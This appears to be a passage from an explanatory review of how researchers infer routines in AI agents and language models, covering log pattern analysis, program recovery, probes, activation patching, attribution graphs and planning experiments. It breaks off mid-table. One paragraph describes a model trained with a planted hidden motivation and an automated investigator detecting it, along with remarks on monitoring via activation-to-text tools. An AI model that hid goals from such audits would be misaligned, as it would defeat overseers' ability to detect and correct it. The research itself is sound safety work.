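In *Understanding Software Engineering Agents*, Bouzenia and Pradel (2025) looked for four-step patterns in 120 runs by three agents that repair software: RepairAgent, AutoCodeRover and OpenHands. They sorted the actions into eight kinds, such as exploring files, generating a fix and running tests, and compared the most common patterns in successful and failed runs. Successful runs tended to mix exploring, explaining, fixing and testing, while failed runs were more repetitive. In RepairAgent's failed runs, 11.3% of consecutive pairs of actions were plain repetitions, compared with 5.3% in its successful runs.

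Repetition may lead to failure, but it also results from failure, because RepairAgent keeps proposing fixes until one works or it runs out of steps. Its failed runs averaged 40 steps and its successful ones 22. Bouzenia and Pradel do not claim that the patterns caused the outcomes, and they did not compare the patterns with a chance baseline. Generating fixes and running tests together made up 43% of all actions, so some sequences of the two would be common even if the actions were shuffled.

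The software around a model can also produce a sequence. RepairAgent's software requires a test after every fix, while AutoCodeRover's main process leaves testing out. An analyst who found "fix, test" throughout RepairAgent's logs would have found a rule that its developers wrote, and we can't infer from the lack of testing in AutoCodeRover's logs whether its language model would test if it had the choice. Running the same model in different software helps to separate the model's routines from the software's rules, as does analysing only the steps where the software leaves the decision to the model.

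The remaining check is whether the agent is more likely to run the sequence when it is needed. Suppose the coding agent often runs the style checker, then the tests for one file, then the full suite. The table uses invented figures and sorts the log by what happened just before.

| Just before | Could the test results have changed? | Sequence follows |
|---|---|---|
| The agent saved a change to code | Yes | 92% |
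| The agent saved a change to a comment | Very unlikely | 89% |
| The agent downloaded a colleague's code changes | Yes | 15% |
| The agent read a file | No | 2% |

An agent that tested when it needed to would have high figures in the first and third rows. This one has high figures in the first and second, so saving a file predicts the sequence much better than need does. Without the third row, the agent might just be cautious about everything. Because the analyst chose this sequence for being common, the percentages should come from new runs, not the ones used to choose it. Even then, the analyst can't tell from the log whether the comment edits happened to come from projects with a written rule about testing. An experiment that assigns the edits at random can rule this out, and it can also change the goal, as in outcome devaluation.

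### Recovering the procedure as a program

A program includes the conditions that start and end a routine, which a list of common sequences leaves out. For example, a program might be "if a file has just been saved, run the style checker, and if it passes, run the tests." *Modeling Others' Minds as Code* (Jha, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes ROTE, a method that infers short programs from behaviour. A language model reads a record of what an actor observed and did, then writes many programs that could have produced that behaviour. ROTE predicts the next action by combining the programs' predictions, weighted by how well each program fits the record.

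To calculate the fit, ROTE assigns a probability of 1 − ε to the action that a program predicts and divides ε equally among the other actions. With six possible actions and an illustrative ε of 0.1, each correct prediction contributes a factor of 0.9 and each wrong one a factor of 0.02. If two programs start out equally probable, one that predicts all 20 moves correctly becomes (0.9/0.02)², or 2,025, times as probable as one that predicts 18 of them correctly.

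In one test, people moved around a grid while acting out ten instructions, and ROTE predicted their next moves about as accurately as other people did. It beat the human predictors on some repetitive tasks, such as going up if possible and otherwise down. People were better at predicting goal-directed tasks, such as moving all the pink blocks to a corner, but also a clockwise patrol. The patrol is about as routine as going up and down, so the type of behaviour doesn't explain all of the difference.

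ROTE inferred programs from a scripted actor's behaviour in one grid, and those programs also predicted the actor's moves in a new grid. They were less accurate in the new grid but still more accurate than the alternatives that Jha and colleagues tried. Testing in a new grid is useful because a program that merely restated the old record would fail there.

Jha and colleagues also restricted the programs to state machines, which have a fixed set of states and rules for moving between them. Predictions got only slightly worse when the actors followed scripts, but much worse for language-model agents doing chores in a simulated home. Jha and colleagues interpret this as a gradient from automatic to goal-directed behaviour. However, the agents in the home could see only part of their surroundings, so the state machines may have failed because of missing information.

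ROTE therefore recovers a candidate procedure but doesn't show that it is a habit. An actor following a short program such as "find a pink block and carry it to the corner" might stop at once if the blocks no longer mattered. Different programs can also produce the same moves.

*ATLAS* (Lopez-Miguel, Bartocci and colleagues, 2026) recovers a state machine with probabilities from repeated runs of one task. A language model proposes labels for each action and its result, merges labels that mean the same thing, and assigns the merged labels to every step. An algorithm called Alergia then arranges the runs in a tree, where runs that begin alike share a branch. It merges points from which the runs continue in similar ways, and it calculates the probability of each transition from how often the runs take it.

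Suppose an agent has to book a meeting room, and we record 20 runs. In every run, the agent first checks the first floor and finds a free room. In 6 runs it books that room at once. In the other 14 it checks the second floor, finds another free room, and then books the first one anyway. Both checks get the same label, "check rooms, room free". If we only counted what follows that label, we would find a booking after 20 of 34 checks, or 59%. Alergia can keep the two checks apart because what follows them differs. A booking comes next after 30% of first checks and all second checks.

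The second check may be a routine, since the agent already had a room. The agent may instead have been comparing rooms, and telling it that any free room will do could show which explanation is right. The observed rate of second checks was 70%, but with only 20 runs, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 48% to 85%. Estimates are less precise for branches that fewer runs reach.

The only case study of ATLAS so far is in computer security, and it used the same model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, to perform the tasks and label the steps. If a model labelled its own second check "confirm the booking", the label would hide the repetition. Lopez-Miguel and colleagues also simplify their results by keeping only the shortest paths to success, which reduced one state machine from 57 states to 7. This makes it easier to see how the agent completes the task, but it would delete the unnecessary second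 check that a search for routines should find.

The state machines do contain useful information. A smaller model succeeded in 23 of 60 runs when it was given suggestions from them one step at a time, compared with 1 of 60 without help. But the state machines also record how the environment responds, so part of this benefit may come from knowledge of the task rather than of the agent.

### Profiles of a model's style

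In *AGENTHABIT*, Song, Yang and colleagues (2026) ran 18 models three times each on 86 everyday tasks and described every run on 23 behavioural axes. One axis is when the agent asks the user questions. In their example, when a parent wants to limit a child's tablet use, Claude asks which device it is, while GPT gives instructions for several devices without asking. Most GPT and Claude models also stated their assumptions, whereas Qwen's and Google's models more often left them out.

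These profiles were fairly stable across tasks. When Song and colleagues built a profile of each model from a random 10% of the tasks, the closest profile built from the remaining tasks belonged to the same model 80% of the time. All the models had the same instructions and the same four tools, so differences in the surrounding software probably don't explain the matches. Self-reports were a poor substitute for the profiles, since models correctly picked their own most common behaviour on 50.9% of the axes, compared with 33.3% for guessing.

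AgentHabit measures style rather than habits, because its profiles average over tasks and a habit depends on a cue. If a cue appeared in only 4 of the 86 tasks, a routine it triggered every time would change the average by less than 5 percentage points. Showing that profiles are stable across random sets of tasks doesn't solve this problem, because each set mixes tasks with and without the cue.

In one experiment, Song and colleagues came closer to testing for a routine by telling two Gemma models to adopt the behaviour the models showed least often on each axis. In the larger model, heavy use of decorative symbols rose from 16.5% to 98.4% of runs, but citing sources throughout the answer rose only from 4.1% to 6.6%. A behaviour that continues despite a clear instruction may be automatic in the sense of being hard to control. Alternatively, the model may have been unable to follow the instruction,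 or this may be another knowing-doing gap, like the one on the button task.

In *On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents*, Zhao, Gao and colleagues (2026) analysed 27,803 of 345,667 published runs, after removing unsuitable runs and limiting how many came from any one combination of model, task and software. The sample covered 80 models and 50 harnesses, the programs that connect a model to its tools. A language model, GPT-OSS-120B, labelled almost a million steps using the ten broad actions from Gao and colleagues. Zhao and colleagues then calculated 318 features of each run, such as how often planning followed reflection or how often the agent wrote "we".

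The researchers estimated the average effect of each task and harness on every feature and subtracted it, so that a model would not seem to test often by habit when its harness encouraged tests. This can't correct for a harness that affects some models more than others. They kept the 79 features that were stable within a task, consistent across tasks and different between models, and reduced these to six factors. One factor, which they call "planful", is high in models that state their next move at almost every step.

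These factors are also styles. Some of the features behind them are short sequences, but each covers only two steps and averages over every situation in which the first step occurs. Requiring consistency across tasks would tend to discard a routine tied to one kind of task. Planfulness correlated with success at 0.38, but it also correlated with release date at 0.42, and newer models tend to succeed more often anyway.

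The labels are a more serious problem. One person labelled 56 of the steps, and their labels agreed only weakly with those from GPT-OSS-120B. κ, the chance-corrected measure that Geirhos and colleagues used to compare errors, was 0.30 overall, 0.22 for planning, −0.06 for reflection and −0.16 for evaluation, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance. The two features that count most towards planfulness, planning after evaluation and planning after reflection, depend on these labels. The factor may therefore separate models reliably without measuring planning. Its stability doesn't rule this out, because a labelling model that mislabels a common phrase in the same way every time will also give stable results.

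The model that labelled AgentHabit's runs did better, agreeing with the majority of three people in 83.5% of 364 cases. Agreement has to be measured separately for each set of labels. Two people using the labels of Gao and colleagues reached a κ of 0.87 on the broad actions, but they were labelling 20 sentences from research papers, which are much tidier than an agent's log.

### "Cognitive habits" in reasoning text

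Models that write out their reasoning often repeat phrases such as "Wait, did I miss anything?" In *Towards Understanding the Cognitive Habits of Large Reasoning Models*, Dong, Fu and colleagues (2025) looked for 16 "habits of mind" that educators associate with good problem-solving, such as persisting, striving for accuracy and finding humour. They wrote or selected 25 tasks for each habit and gave them to 16 models. GPT-4.1-mini then decided whether each chain of thought displayed the habit, and had to quote a sentence as evidence. DeepSeek-R1, for example, expressed wonderment in 8 of the 25 tasks meant to encourage it.

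The result is how often a model puts a certain kind of thought into words when the task encourages it. A habit in the sense used here would also appear when the task doesn't encourage it, but these tasks can't test for that because Dong and colleagues designed each set to bring out its habit. Dong and colleagues also point out that the method may miss habits that influence the reasoning without appearing in it. It can also count a habit that isn't there, since a model can write "let me double-check" without checking anything.

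*Cognitive Foundations for Reasoning and Their Manifestation in LLMs* comes closer to finding a pattern used where it doesn't fit. It covers 192,000 reasoning traces from 18 models and reports that the models' reasoning narrows to rigid, step-by-step processing on ill-structured problems, which lack a clear goal or method. A learned routine would look like this if training had mostly rewarded working through well-defined problems in order. But a model would also behave like this if it knew no other way to approach an open-ended problem.

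A more direct test would vary whether a phrase is needed. A researcher could give a model the same sum twice, once with a note that a calculator has confirmed the answer and once without, and record how often it writes "did I miss anything?" and whether it then rechecks a step. If the phrase is equally common in both versions and rarely leads to a check, it probably has little to do with finding mistakes. The researcher could then look for what triggers it, for instance by testing whether it tends to appear just after the model first states an answer, whatever the problem.

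## What does looking inside the system add?

Behavioural tests rule out some procedures but often leave several that fit. The coding agent that doesn't run the invoice tests after changing the date-formatting file may have chosen tests by their names, or it may have traced which code depends on the change and overlooked the invoices. These procedures should look different in the activations, because an agent that traces connections has to work out which files are affected before it picks the tests.

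He, Achterberg and colleagues (2024) use the example of a supermarket cash register, which could add in decimal or binary and run on gears or a chip. Watching the register rules out some possible procedures, and opening it rules out more, because a given mechanism can run only certain procedures.

### Finding information with probes

Researchers have used probes to read a model's answer before it finishes reasoning and to reconstruct an agent's map of a grid. The simplest kind, a linear probe, calculates a weighted sum of the activations for each possible answer and picks the answer with the highest sum.

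In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) used linear probes to find where Llama3-8B, an open model from Meta, computes the answer to a prompt such as "226 − 68 =". They trained a separate probe for every layer at each of the prompt's four tokens. The probes recovered the answer accurately only at the last token, the equals sign, and only from about halfway through the model's 32 layers.

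Suppose the coding agent skipped the invoice tests, but a probe detects from its activations that the invoices use the date-formatting file. The agent probably had that fact, so ignorance is a poor explanation for its mistake. But the probe can't show whether the agent used the fact when choosing which tests to run.

### Changing activations to see what matters

Activation patching tests whether particular activations affect the output. The researcher runs the model on one prompt and stores its activations, then runs it on another prompt, replaces some of the activations with the stored ones, and checks whether the output changes.

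Nikankin and colleagues ran the model on "226 − 68 =", whose answer is 158, and overwrote one component at a time with its activations from "21 + 17 =", whose answer is 38. Suppose, with invented figures, that overwriting one component has this effect:

| | Before patching | After patching |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of 158 | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| Probability of 38 | 0.001 | 0.003 |

Their score for a component is

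E = ½ × [(P\*(38) − P(38)) / P(38) + (P(158) − P\*(158)) / P\*(158)]

where P is a probability before patching and P\* is the same probability afterwards. Here E is ½ × (2 + 1), or 1.5, while a component with no effect would score 0. Two-thirds of this score comes from an answer that is still very unlikely, so a high score doesn't mean that the model would now answer 38.

These two prompts differ in both numbers and in the operation, so the score shows that a component matters but not what it contributes. Prompts that differ in fewer ways give a more specific test. For example, 36 + 59 is 95 and 32 + 53 is 85. The numbers being added have the same tens digits and both totals end in 5, but only 36 + 59 involves a carry. If overwriting a component changes the answer from 95 to 85, the component must pass on more than the last digit. It could be passing on the carry or a rough estimate of the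 total, since both are lower for 32 + 53.

A researcher could take a task in which the coding agent did run the invoice tests, and replace the activations that represent the connection between the two files with activations from a similar project where the invoices don't use the date file. If the agent then drops the invoice tests, the connection influenced its choice. If it still runs them, it may have chosen them for another reason, or the patch may have missed another copy of the information, as single-layer patches may have done in the grid-world study. To check, the researcher could apply the same patch and ask the agent which files use the date formatter. If that answer changes but the choice of tests doesn't, the agent probably represents the connection without using it to choose tests.

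### A bag of heuristics

Nikankin and colleagues used patching to work out how Llama3-8B does arithmetic. The model treats every whole number up to 1,000 as a single token, so it has to produce the whole answer in one step. For each of the four basic operations, they used 100 prompts, all of which the model answered correctly.

Nikankin and colleagues patched attention heads, which move information between tokens, and multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), which transform the information at each token. A few attention heads copied the numbers and the operation to the last position, where MLPs in the second half of the network produced the answer. To check that these were the important parts, the researchers replaced the activations of all the others with averages over many arithmetic prompts. The model kept 96% of its performance, measured by the right answer's score relative to the highest-scoring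 answer.

An MLP contains thousands of neurons. Each neuron adds a fixed pattern of numbers to the calculation, scaled by its activation, and that pattern can make some answers more likely. When Nikankin and colleagues patched neurons one at a time, few mattered. About 200 per layer, or 1.5%, were enough for the model to answer correctly.

They then plotted each important neuron's activation for different pairs of numbers. Many neurons had a pattern that a person could describe as a simple rule. One neuron was highly active when the answer to a subtraction was between 150 and 180, and it made the model more likely to answer with a number in that range. Other neurons responded to whether a number was even, whether it contained certain digits, or whether the two numbers were equal. A program counted a neuron as following a rule if the prompts that most strongly activated it overlapped by more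 than 60% with the prompts to which the rule applied. It found at least one rule for 91% of the 3,200 neurons examined for each operation.

These rules can give the answer only in combination. Suppose one neuron makes answers from 150 to 180 more likely, another does the same for answers that end in 8, and a third for answers from 140 to 165. Only 158 satisfies all three rules. Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59 in a similar way.

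A program that compares thousands of neurons with many possible rules will find some matches by chance, so Nikankin and colleagues also removed neurons by setting their activations to zero. Removing all the neurons for one rule reduced accuracy, initially 95%, by an average of 29 percentage points on prompts where that rule applied. The drop was usually smaller on other prompts. Accuracy stayed well above zero partly because the remaining rules still favoured the right answer.

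In a stronger test, the researchers worked out which rules should apply to each prompt and removed the neurons that best fitted those rules. Accuracy fell much further than when they removed the same number of neurons whose rules didn't apply. In another model, Pythia-6.9B, removing 25 neurons per layer whose rules did apply brought accuracy close to zero.

Nikankin and colleagues call this method a "bag of heuristics". A heuristic is a rule of thumb, and the rules form a "bag" because their contributions add up, so their order doesn't matter. They contrast this method with a general algorithm, which would work for all numbers, and with memorising every sum. The description is a little too simple for the neurons that respond to only one of the two numbers, since these often pass on information for later neurons to use.

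Prompts the model got wrong had more matching neurons on average than those it got right, so its mistakes did not come from a shortage of rules. However, the neurons' total support for the right answer was slightly lower on the prompts it got wrong.

The study also examined copies of Pythia-6.9B saved during training. The rules found in the final model appeared gradually, and at earlier stages they already accounted for an average of 79% of what all the rules contributed to performance. Nikankin and colleagues found no sign that the rules had replaced a different method. They acknowledge that they chose the types of rule by looking for patterns people recognise, and that models that read one digit at a time might work differently.

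### What later work confirmed and revised

Later studies have found similar neurons but questioned whether they form a bag of heuristics. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) found neurons in Llama 3.1 8B that track whether a sum is even and others that track its last digit, as some of the internal features Anthropic found in Claude do.

*Modular Arithmetic* (2025) suggests that these seemingly unrelated rules may be parts of a digit-by-digit calculation, in which separate groups of components handle the units, tens and hundreds. A neuron that responds to even results was in the units group, as expected, since the last digit determines whether a number is even. A neuron for results from 900 to 999 was in the hundreds group. The paper describes these results as preliminary, and the calculation wouldn't necessarily be the school method, which also passes carries from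 one digit to the next.

*Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (Kantamneni and Tegmark, 2025) argues that models represent numbers partly as angles, like the position of a clock hand, and add them by combining the angles. On a clock with ten hours, the angle gives the last digit, so a neuron that tracks the last digit could fit either this account or the bag-of-heuristics account.

Another question is whether a model has one routine for addition or several. Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026), in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, gave three Llama models the same calculations written as plain sums, word problems and Python code. They identified the most important neurons for each format separately, and a small set was important in all three. In Llama-3-8B, the overlap was greatest among the top 50 to 100 neurons per layer. Lower-ranked neurons tended to be specific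 to one format.

Naganna and colleagues then looked at calculations that a model got right in one format and wrong in another. Copying the shared neurons' activations from the successful run into the failed one corrected more than 97% of the wrong answers for addition and subtraction. They conclude that the formats use the same mechanism and that it fails when its activations are wrong. But they copied activations from late layers at the last token, where probes can already decode the answer, so the patch may have just supplied the right answer. The overlap in neurons between formats is therefore better evidence of a common routine than the high correction rate.

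### Tracing a path from input to output

Patching can identify which parts of a network matter without showing how they work together. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) used attribution graphs to propose a path through Claude 3.5 Haiku from the prompt to the answer.

A single neuron often seems to do several unrelated jobs, so the researchers first trained a replacement for the model's MLPs. The replacement has 30 million features, which work like neurons. Only a few are active at a time, and each often corresponds to a recognisable concept. For a given prompt, the researchers calculated how much each active feature contributed to later features and to the answer, deleted the minor contributions, and grouped features with similar meanings by hand. The resulting graph of contributions is a hypothesis about the original model, which they tested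 by changing that model's activations.

One prompt asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas. The model could have answered "Austin" from a memorised link between Dallas and Austin, or by working out that the state was Texas and then recalling its capital. The graph contained a path through Texas and a more direct one. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced the Texas features with California ones, the model answered "Sacramento", so it must have been using the intermediate step to some extent, which the original answer alone could not show.

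Lindsey and colleagues estimate that attribution graphs give satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and their published examples are successes. *AI safety at the frontier paper highlights July 25* (2025), a research digest, similarly reports that the graphs worked on several models but explained only a minority of prompts. Even successful graphs are partial and may contain artefacts of the tool. According to Anthropic, a person needs several hours to understand the graph for a prompt of a few dozen words.

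The graphs also leave out part of how the model works, because they treat where attention heads move information as fixed. Some follow-up tests are weaker than they appear because the method holds activations before a chosen layer at fixed values, so certain changes in those layers match the graph automatically. Lindsey and colleagues therefore regard changes in the model's output as the most important evidence. A coding agent's session may contain thousands of lines, so tracing its whole decision to run the tests is a much larger job than explaining one short answer.

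### Signals that start a learned task

Behavioural tests can vary a routine's cue, but they can't easily start the procedure without one. Research on function vectors comes closer to starting it without a cue.

If a prompt lists "hot: cold" and "tall: short" and then gives "fast:", a language model will usually answer "slow", although the prompt doesn't name the task. In *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, Todd and colleagues (2023) averaged the outputs of a small number of attention heads over many such prompts and summed them into one list of numbers, the function vector. When they added this vector to the model's activations on a prompt with no examples, the model often still performed the task. The vector also worked in ordinary sentences that looked nothing like the lists.

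Lindsey and colleagues found something similar in Claude 3.5 Haiku and compared it to function vectors. They asked the model for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. In each language, one group of features represented the task of finding an opposite, another the word "small", and a third the language of the answer. When they suppressed the features for opposites and added features for synonyms taken from an English prompt, the model gave a synonym in whichever language the prompt used. They could also change the word or the language without changing the task.

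The signal therefore selects a procedure that works on different inputs, rather than containing the answer. However, Lindsey and colleagues had to make the synonym features about six times as strong as in an ordinary request for a synonym, so the model may also rely on other signals when it responds to a normal prompt.

A routine can also respond to a much broader range of inputs than its name suggests. One of the features that helped Claude 3.5 Haiku add 36 and 59 responds when one number ends in 6 and the other in 9. Lindsey and colleagues found the same feature active in a citation to volume 36 of an academic journal. The journal's first volume appeared in 1960, so volume 36 appeared in 1995, which is 1959 plus 36. When they replaced this feature with one for two numbers that both end in 9, the model predicted 1998 instead. The model was using an addition routine even though the prompt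 didn't ask for a sum, so a researcher who tested addition only with written sums would have missed this use of it.

A researcher could look for such a signal in the coding agent by comparing its activations just after it saves a file with those after similar steps that don't lead to tests. They could then steer the agent with the difference, as in the tool-calling study. Adding the difference when the agent has only read a file might make it run the style checker, the tests for that file and then the full suite. Subtracting it after the agent edits a comment might stop it from running these checks. These results would suggest that one signal starts the whole sequence. But adding the difference might only make the word "test" more likely, so the researcher should also check that steering works in projects whose test commands have different names.

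### Planning or reacting

A system that plans works out something about a later step and uses it to choose an earlier one, while a system that only reacts chooses each step from the present situation. Both can produce the same behaviour. For example, a rhyming line of verse doesn't show when the writer thought of the rhyme.

Lindsey and colleagues studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes a rhyming couplet. Given the first line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the model ended the second with "starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. The researchers had expected it to write word by word and look for a rhyme only at the end.

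When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features at the line break, the next line ended in "habit", and when they added "green", it ended in "green". The earlier words in that line also changed to lead up to the new ending. If the rabbit features had merely accompanied the first line, suppressing them shouldn't have changed the next one. Making the same change at other tokens had no effect on the last word, so the model seems to have used the plan at the line break.

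In another test, Lindsey and colleagues added either "rabbit" or "green" at the line break in 25 poems, and the next line ended with that word in 70% of cases. They found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. The model may not always plan its rhymes, or the replacement model may lack features for some words.

In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) used a different tool to find the same kind of planning in a more capable model, Claude Opus 4.6. They edited the activations at the line break to replace a plan about a rabbit with one about a mouse. This worked about half the time, and some of the resulting lines were odd, such as one that ended with a mouse "in a house of a cat".

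Game-playing networks provide both behavioural and internal evidence of planning. In *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning* (2019), Guez and colleagues trained networks by trial and error on puzzles such as Sokoban, in which the player pushes boxes onto targets and one bad push can make the puzzle impossible. The networks had no built-in planning procedure, but they solved more puzzles when given extra rounds of internal computation before moving. This suggests planning, since a planner can use the extra time to look further ahead. But the extra rounds might also have helped a network that only reacts, for example by giving it longer to process the board.

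Bush and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, therefore looked inside a network of this kind. They used probes to predict from its activations where the agent would later move and in which direction it would push the boxes. Together, these predictions formed routes across the board, which the network extended and corrected as it computed. Changing the activations to represent a different route could make the agent follow it, even if that route was worse. The probes alone might have detected only a by-product of the network's next move, but it is hard to explain in that case why changing the activations changed the agent's route.

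In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024), Jenner and colleagues used patching to study a network that chose its move in a single pass and so could not be tested by adding rounds of computation. In puzzles where the best first move depended on a later one, overwriting the activations at the later move's square made the network much less likely to find the first move. Overwriting most other squares had far less effect. The network was therefore using information about a move it had not yet made.

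A model that plans ahead may still be following a learned routine. Claude may have learned to choose a rhyme at every line break in a couplet, and may do so even when the user no longer wants the poem to rhyme. The internal experiments show how the model produces the line, but not whether the planning is a habit. To test that, a researcher would have to change the goal, for example by asking for a second line that doesn't rhyme and checking whether the rhyme features still become active and affect the line.

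### From complete explanations to practical tools

In December 2026, Anthropic's interpretability team announced that it had moved away from trying to explain neural networks completely. It now concentrates on work likely to help with AI safety immediately or within about 18 months (Lindsey, 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update*). One reason is that newer models can solve more problems without writing down their reasoning. Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better at this than earlier Claude models. The team also increasingly has to investigate why models have behaved badly. A team at Google DeepMind had made a similar change a year earlier (Nanda, Engels et al., 2025, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*).

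One of the newer tools, the natural language autoencoder, translates activations into text. It uses two modified copies of the model under study. One copy turns an activation pattern into a written description, and the other rebuilds the pattern from that description alone. Training rewards the pair when the rebuilt pattern is close to the original. The versions that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested recovered about 60% to 80% of the variation in the activations.

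The researchers used the tool to investigate why an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language, which looks like an unwanted routine. The tool's descriptions suggested that the model had taken small, misleading details as signs that the user's first language was Russian, well before it wrote any Russian. In one prompt the word "vodka" might have been the cue, but the model still answered in Russian when the researchers changed it to "champagne". The descriptions led them to a likely source, faulty training examples that paired prompts translated into English with answers still in the original language. They could confirm the fault by reading the training data.

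The descriptions can also be wrong. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports a description that quoted a phrase about a white jacket when the phrase did not appear in the prompt. A reader can catch this error by checking the prompt, but a claim about what the model was thinking is much harder to check. Training rewards descriptions from which the other copy can rebuild the activations, which is not quite the same as rewarding true ones. Anthropic therefore looks for recurring themes and tries to confirm them by other methods. The tool also takes a lot of compute, because it writes hundreds of tokens about each activation pattern it reads.

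In one test, an automated investigator studied a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku with a planted hidden motivation that led to dozens of odd behaviours, such as putting chocolate in every recipe. The investigator, which had no access to the training data that planted the motivation, identified it in 12% to 15% of attempts with the tool and in less than 3% without it. Anthropic already uses tools that translate activations into text as a basis for monitoring its models, but Lindsey does not consider them reliable enough to be a primary defence.

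Some researchers still think that a much fuller explanation is possible. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026), Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire argues that most neurons in modern models can be understood directly, without first training a replacement model. Preliminary checks of one open model, Qwen3-32B, suggested that about 90% of the neuron responses examined had one main job. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *I Can See Everything*, considers this important progress but warns that the 90% figure is not directly comparable with much lower earlier estimates and does not mean interpretability will soon be solved. Knowing what each neuron does would make routines easier to find, but researchers would still have to work out how the neurons combine. For example, Nikankin and colleagues described most of the important arithmetic neurons as simple rules, but later studies reach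 different conclusions about the procedure those rules make up.

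## Could a different procedure produce the same behaviour?

Researchers who agree on which neurons matter for a sum can still disagree about the procedure those neurons carry out. All evidence about routines has this problem, because a finite record always fits more than one procedure. Suppose the coding agent has run the full test suite after each of 500 edits, all to files of fewer than 10,000 lines. It may run the suite after every edit, or only after edits to files below that length. A procedure is identifiable, in the statistical sense, when the evidence and the assumptions together leave only one candidate.

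### The clock and the pizza

Collecting more answers doesn't always help, because two procedures can give the same answer to every possible question. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained small networks on modular addition, where numbers wrap round like the hours on a clock. A three-hour meeting that starts at 10, for example, ends at 1. Their networks used 59 numbers instead of 12, so there were only 3,481 (59 × 59) possible questions, yet the networks learned different methods.

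Both of the main methods represent numbers as points on a circle. On a 12-hour clock, each hour is worth 30°, so 10 is at 300° and 3 is at 90°. The clock method adds these angles to get 390°, which is a full turn plus 30°, so the answer is 1. A network stores each point as two coordinates, the cosine and sine of its angle, and can add the angles by multiplying coordinates:

cos(300° + 90°) = cos 300° × cos 90° − sin 300° × sin 90° = 0.5 × 0 − (−0.87) × 1 = 0.87

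A similar formula gives a sine of 0.5, and the point (0.87, 0.5) is at 30°.

The pizza method averages the two points instead. The midpoint between 10 and 3 is (0.25, 0.07), at an angle of 15°. The midpoints of all pairs that add up to 1 lie on the same line through the centre, so the network can find the answer by identifying which line the midpoint is closest to. These lines divide the circle into slices, like a pizza. The method fails when two numbers are opposite each other, such as 1 and 7, because their midpoint is the centre, where all the lines cross.

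With a single circle, the clock method gives the right answer the same score for every pair of numbers, while the pizza method gives it a score of |cos(*d*/2)|, where *d* is the angle between the two numbers.

| Sum | Right answer | Its score, clock method | Its score, pizza method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 + 7 | 1 | 1 | 0.97 |
| 10 + 3 | 1 | 1 | 0.26 |
| 1 + 7 | 8 | 1 | 0 |

A trained network can compensate by using several circles that arrange the numbers differently, so that numbers far apart on one circle are closer on another. One pizza network answered 32.8% of questions correctly with only one of its circles and 91.4% with three.

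The scores helped to distinguish methods that gave the same answers. In one network, the right answer's score depended heavily on the distance between the two numbers, as expected with the pizza method. In another, the distance hardly mattered. Zhong and colleagues also calculated how a small change to each number's representation would affect the score. Averaging treats the two numbers alike, so the two effects should match in a pizza network, but they generally differ in a clock network. The effects were 99% similar in one network and 33% similar in the other.

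When each circle was examined separately, the clock formula still accounted for about 75% of the variation in the pizza network's scores, while the pizza formula accounted for 99%. A researcher who had thought only of the clock method might have accepted 75% as a reasonable fit.

Whether these are two procedures depends on the level of description. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that clock and pizza networks both use an approximate form of the Chinese remainder theorem, which lets one recover a number from its remainders after division by several smaller numbers. Each group of neurons favours a set of roughly evenly spaced answers, and together the groups single out one answer. This description may be enough to explain why both kinds of network succeed, but predicting which sums a network is likely to get wrong requires knowing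 whether it uses the pizza method.

### Many explanations of one small network

Zhong and colleagues could tell their networks apart because they had two candidate procedures and knew where they would differ. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, counted how many explanations of a network pass the usual tests when researchers search more widely. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute "exclusive or", which outputs 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. One way to compute this is "A or B, but not both", and another is "A without B, or B without A".

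Testing every way of removing parts of the network revealed 85 smaller circuits that still gave the right output every time. The neurons in each circuit could be read as logical steps, such as "A or B", in an average of about 536 ways. This gave more than 45,000 explanations in all, most of them incompatible with one another.

Méloux and colleagues also worked in the opposite direction. They chose two algorithms and searched for neurons that might carry out the steps. They tested each match by changing activations, much as in activation patching, and checking whether the output changed as it should if the network used that algorithm. Both algorithms passed perfectly, and they found 159 ways to match them to the network. A perfect result therefore doesn't guarantee that an explanation is the only one.

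The task is so simple that, apart from added noise, the network has only four possible inputs, so an explanation has few chances to fail. When Méloux and colleagues trained networks on up to four logical functions at once, the number of explanations fell, which suggests that training a language model on many tasks might also reduce the number. But the number rose when they made the networks larger. They argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear in large models needs to show why.

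They also ask whether it matters if an explanation is unique. A researcher may be able to predict that the coding agent will run the full suite after a comment edit, or stop it from doing so, without knowing which of several circuits is responsible. The choice of explanation matters if the candidates predict different behaviour in an untested situation.

### Accurate predictions that respond to the wrong things

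Researchers sometimes train a model to predict people's choices and then use it as a stand-in for the people. If they remove information about past rewards from its input and the model still predicts almost as well, that does not by itself show that rewards had little influence on the people's choices.

*Better Behavioral Prediction, More Faithful Model Ablations?* (Xie, 2026) tested this inference with simulated people who followed a known rule. In one task they chose among four options whose rewards drifted over time, and in the other they searched a grid where nearby squares gave similar rewards. Xie trained several models to predict the choices, then replaced each person's past rewards with someone else's, left the past choices unchanged, and checked whether each model's predictions changed in the same way as the true rule's.

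The table shows results for simulated people whose choices depended only on rewards and some randomness. Lower numbers are better in every column. "Response error" measures the difference between the change in a model's predictions and the change in the true rule's predictions.

| | Prediction error, four options | Response error, four options | Prediction error, grid | Response error, grid |
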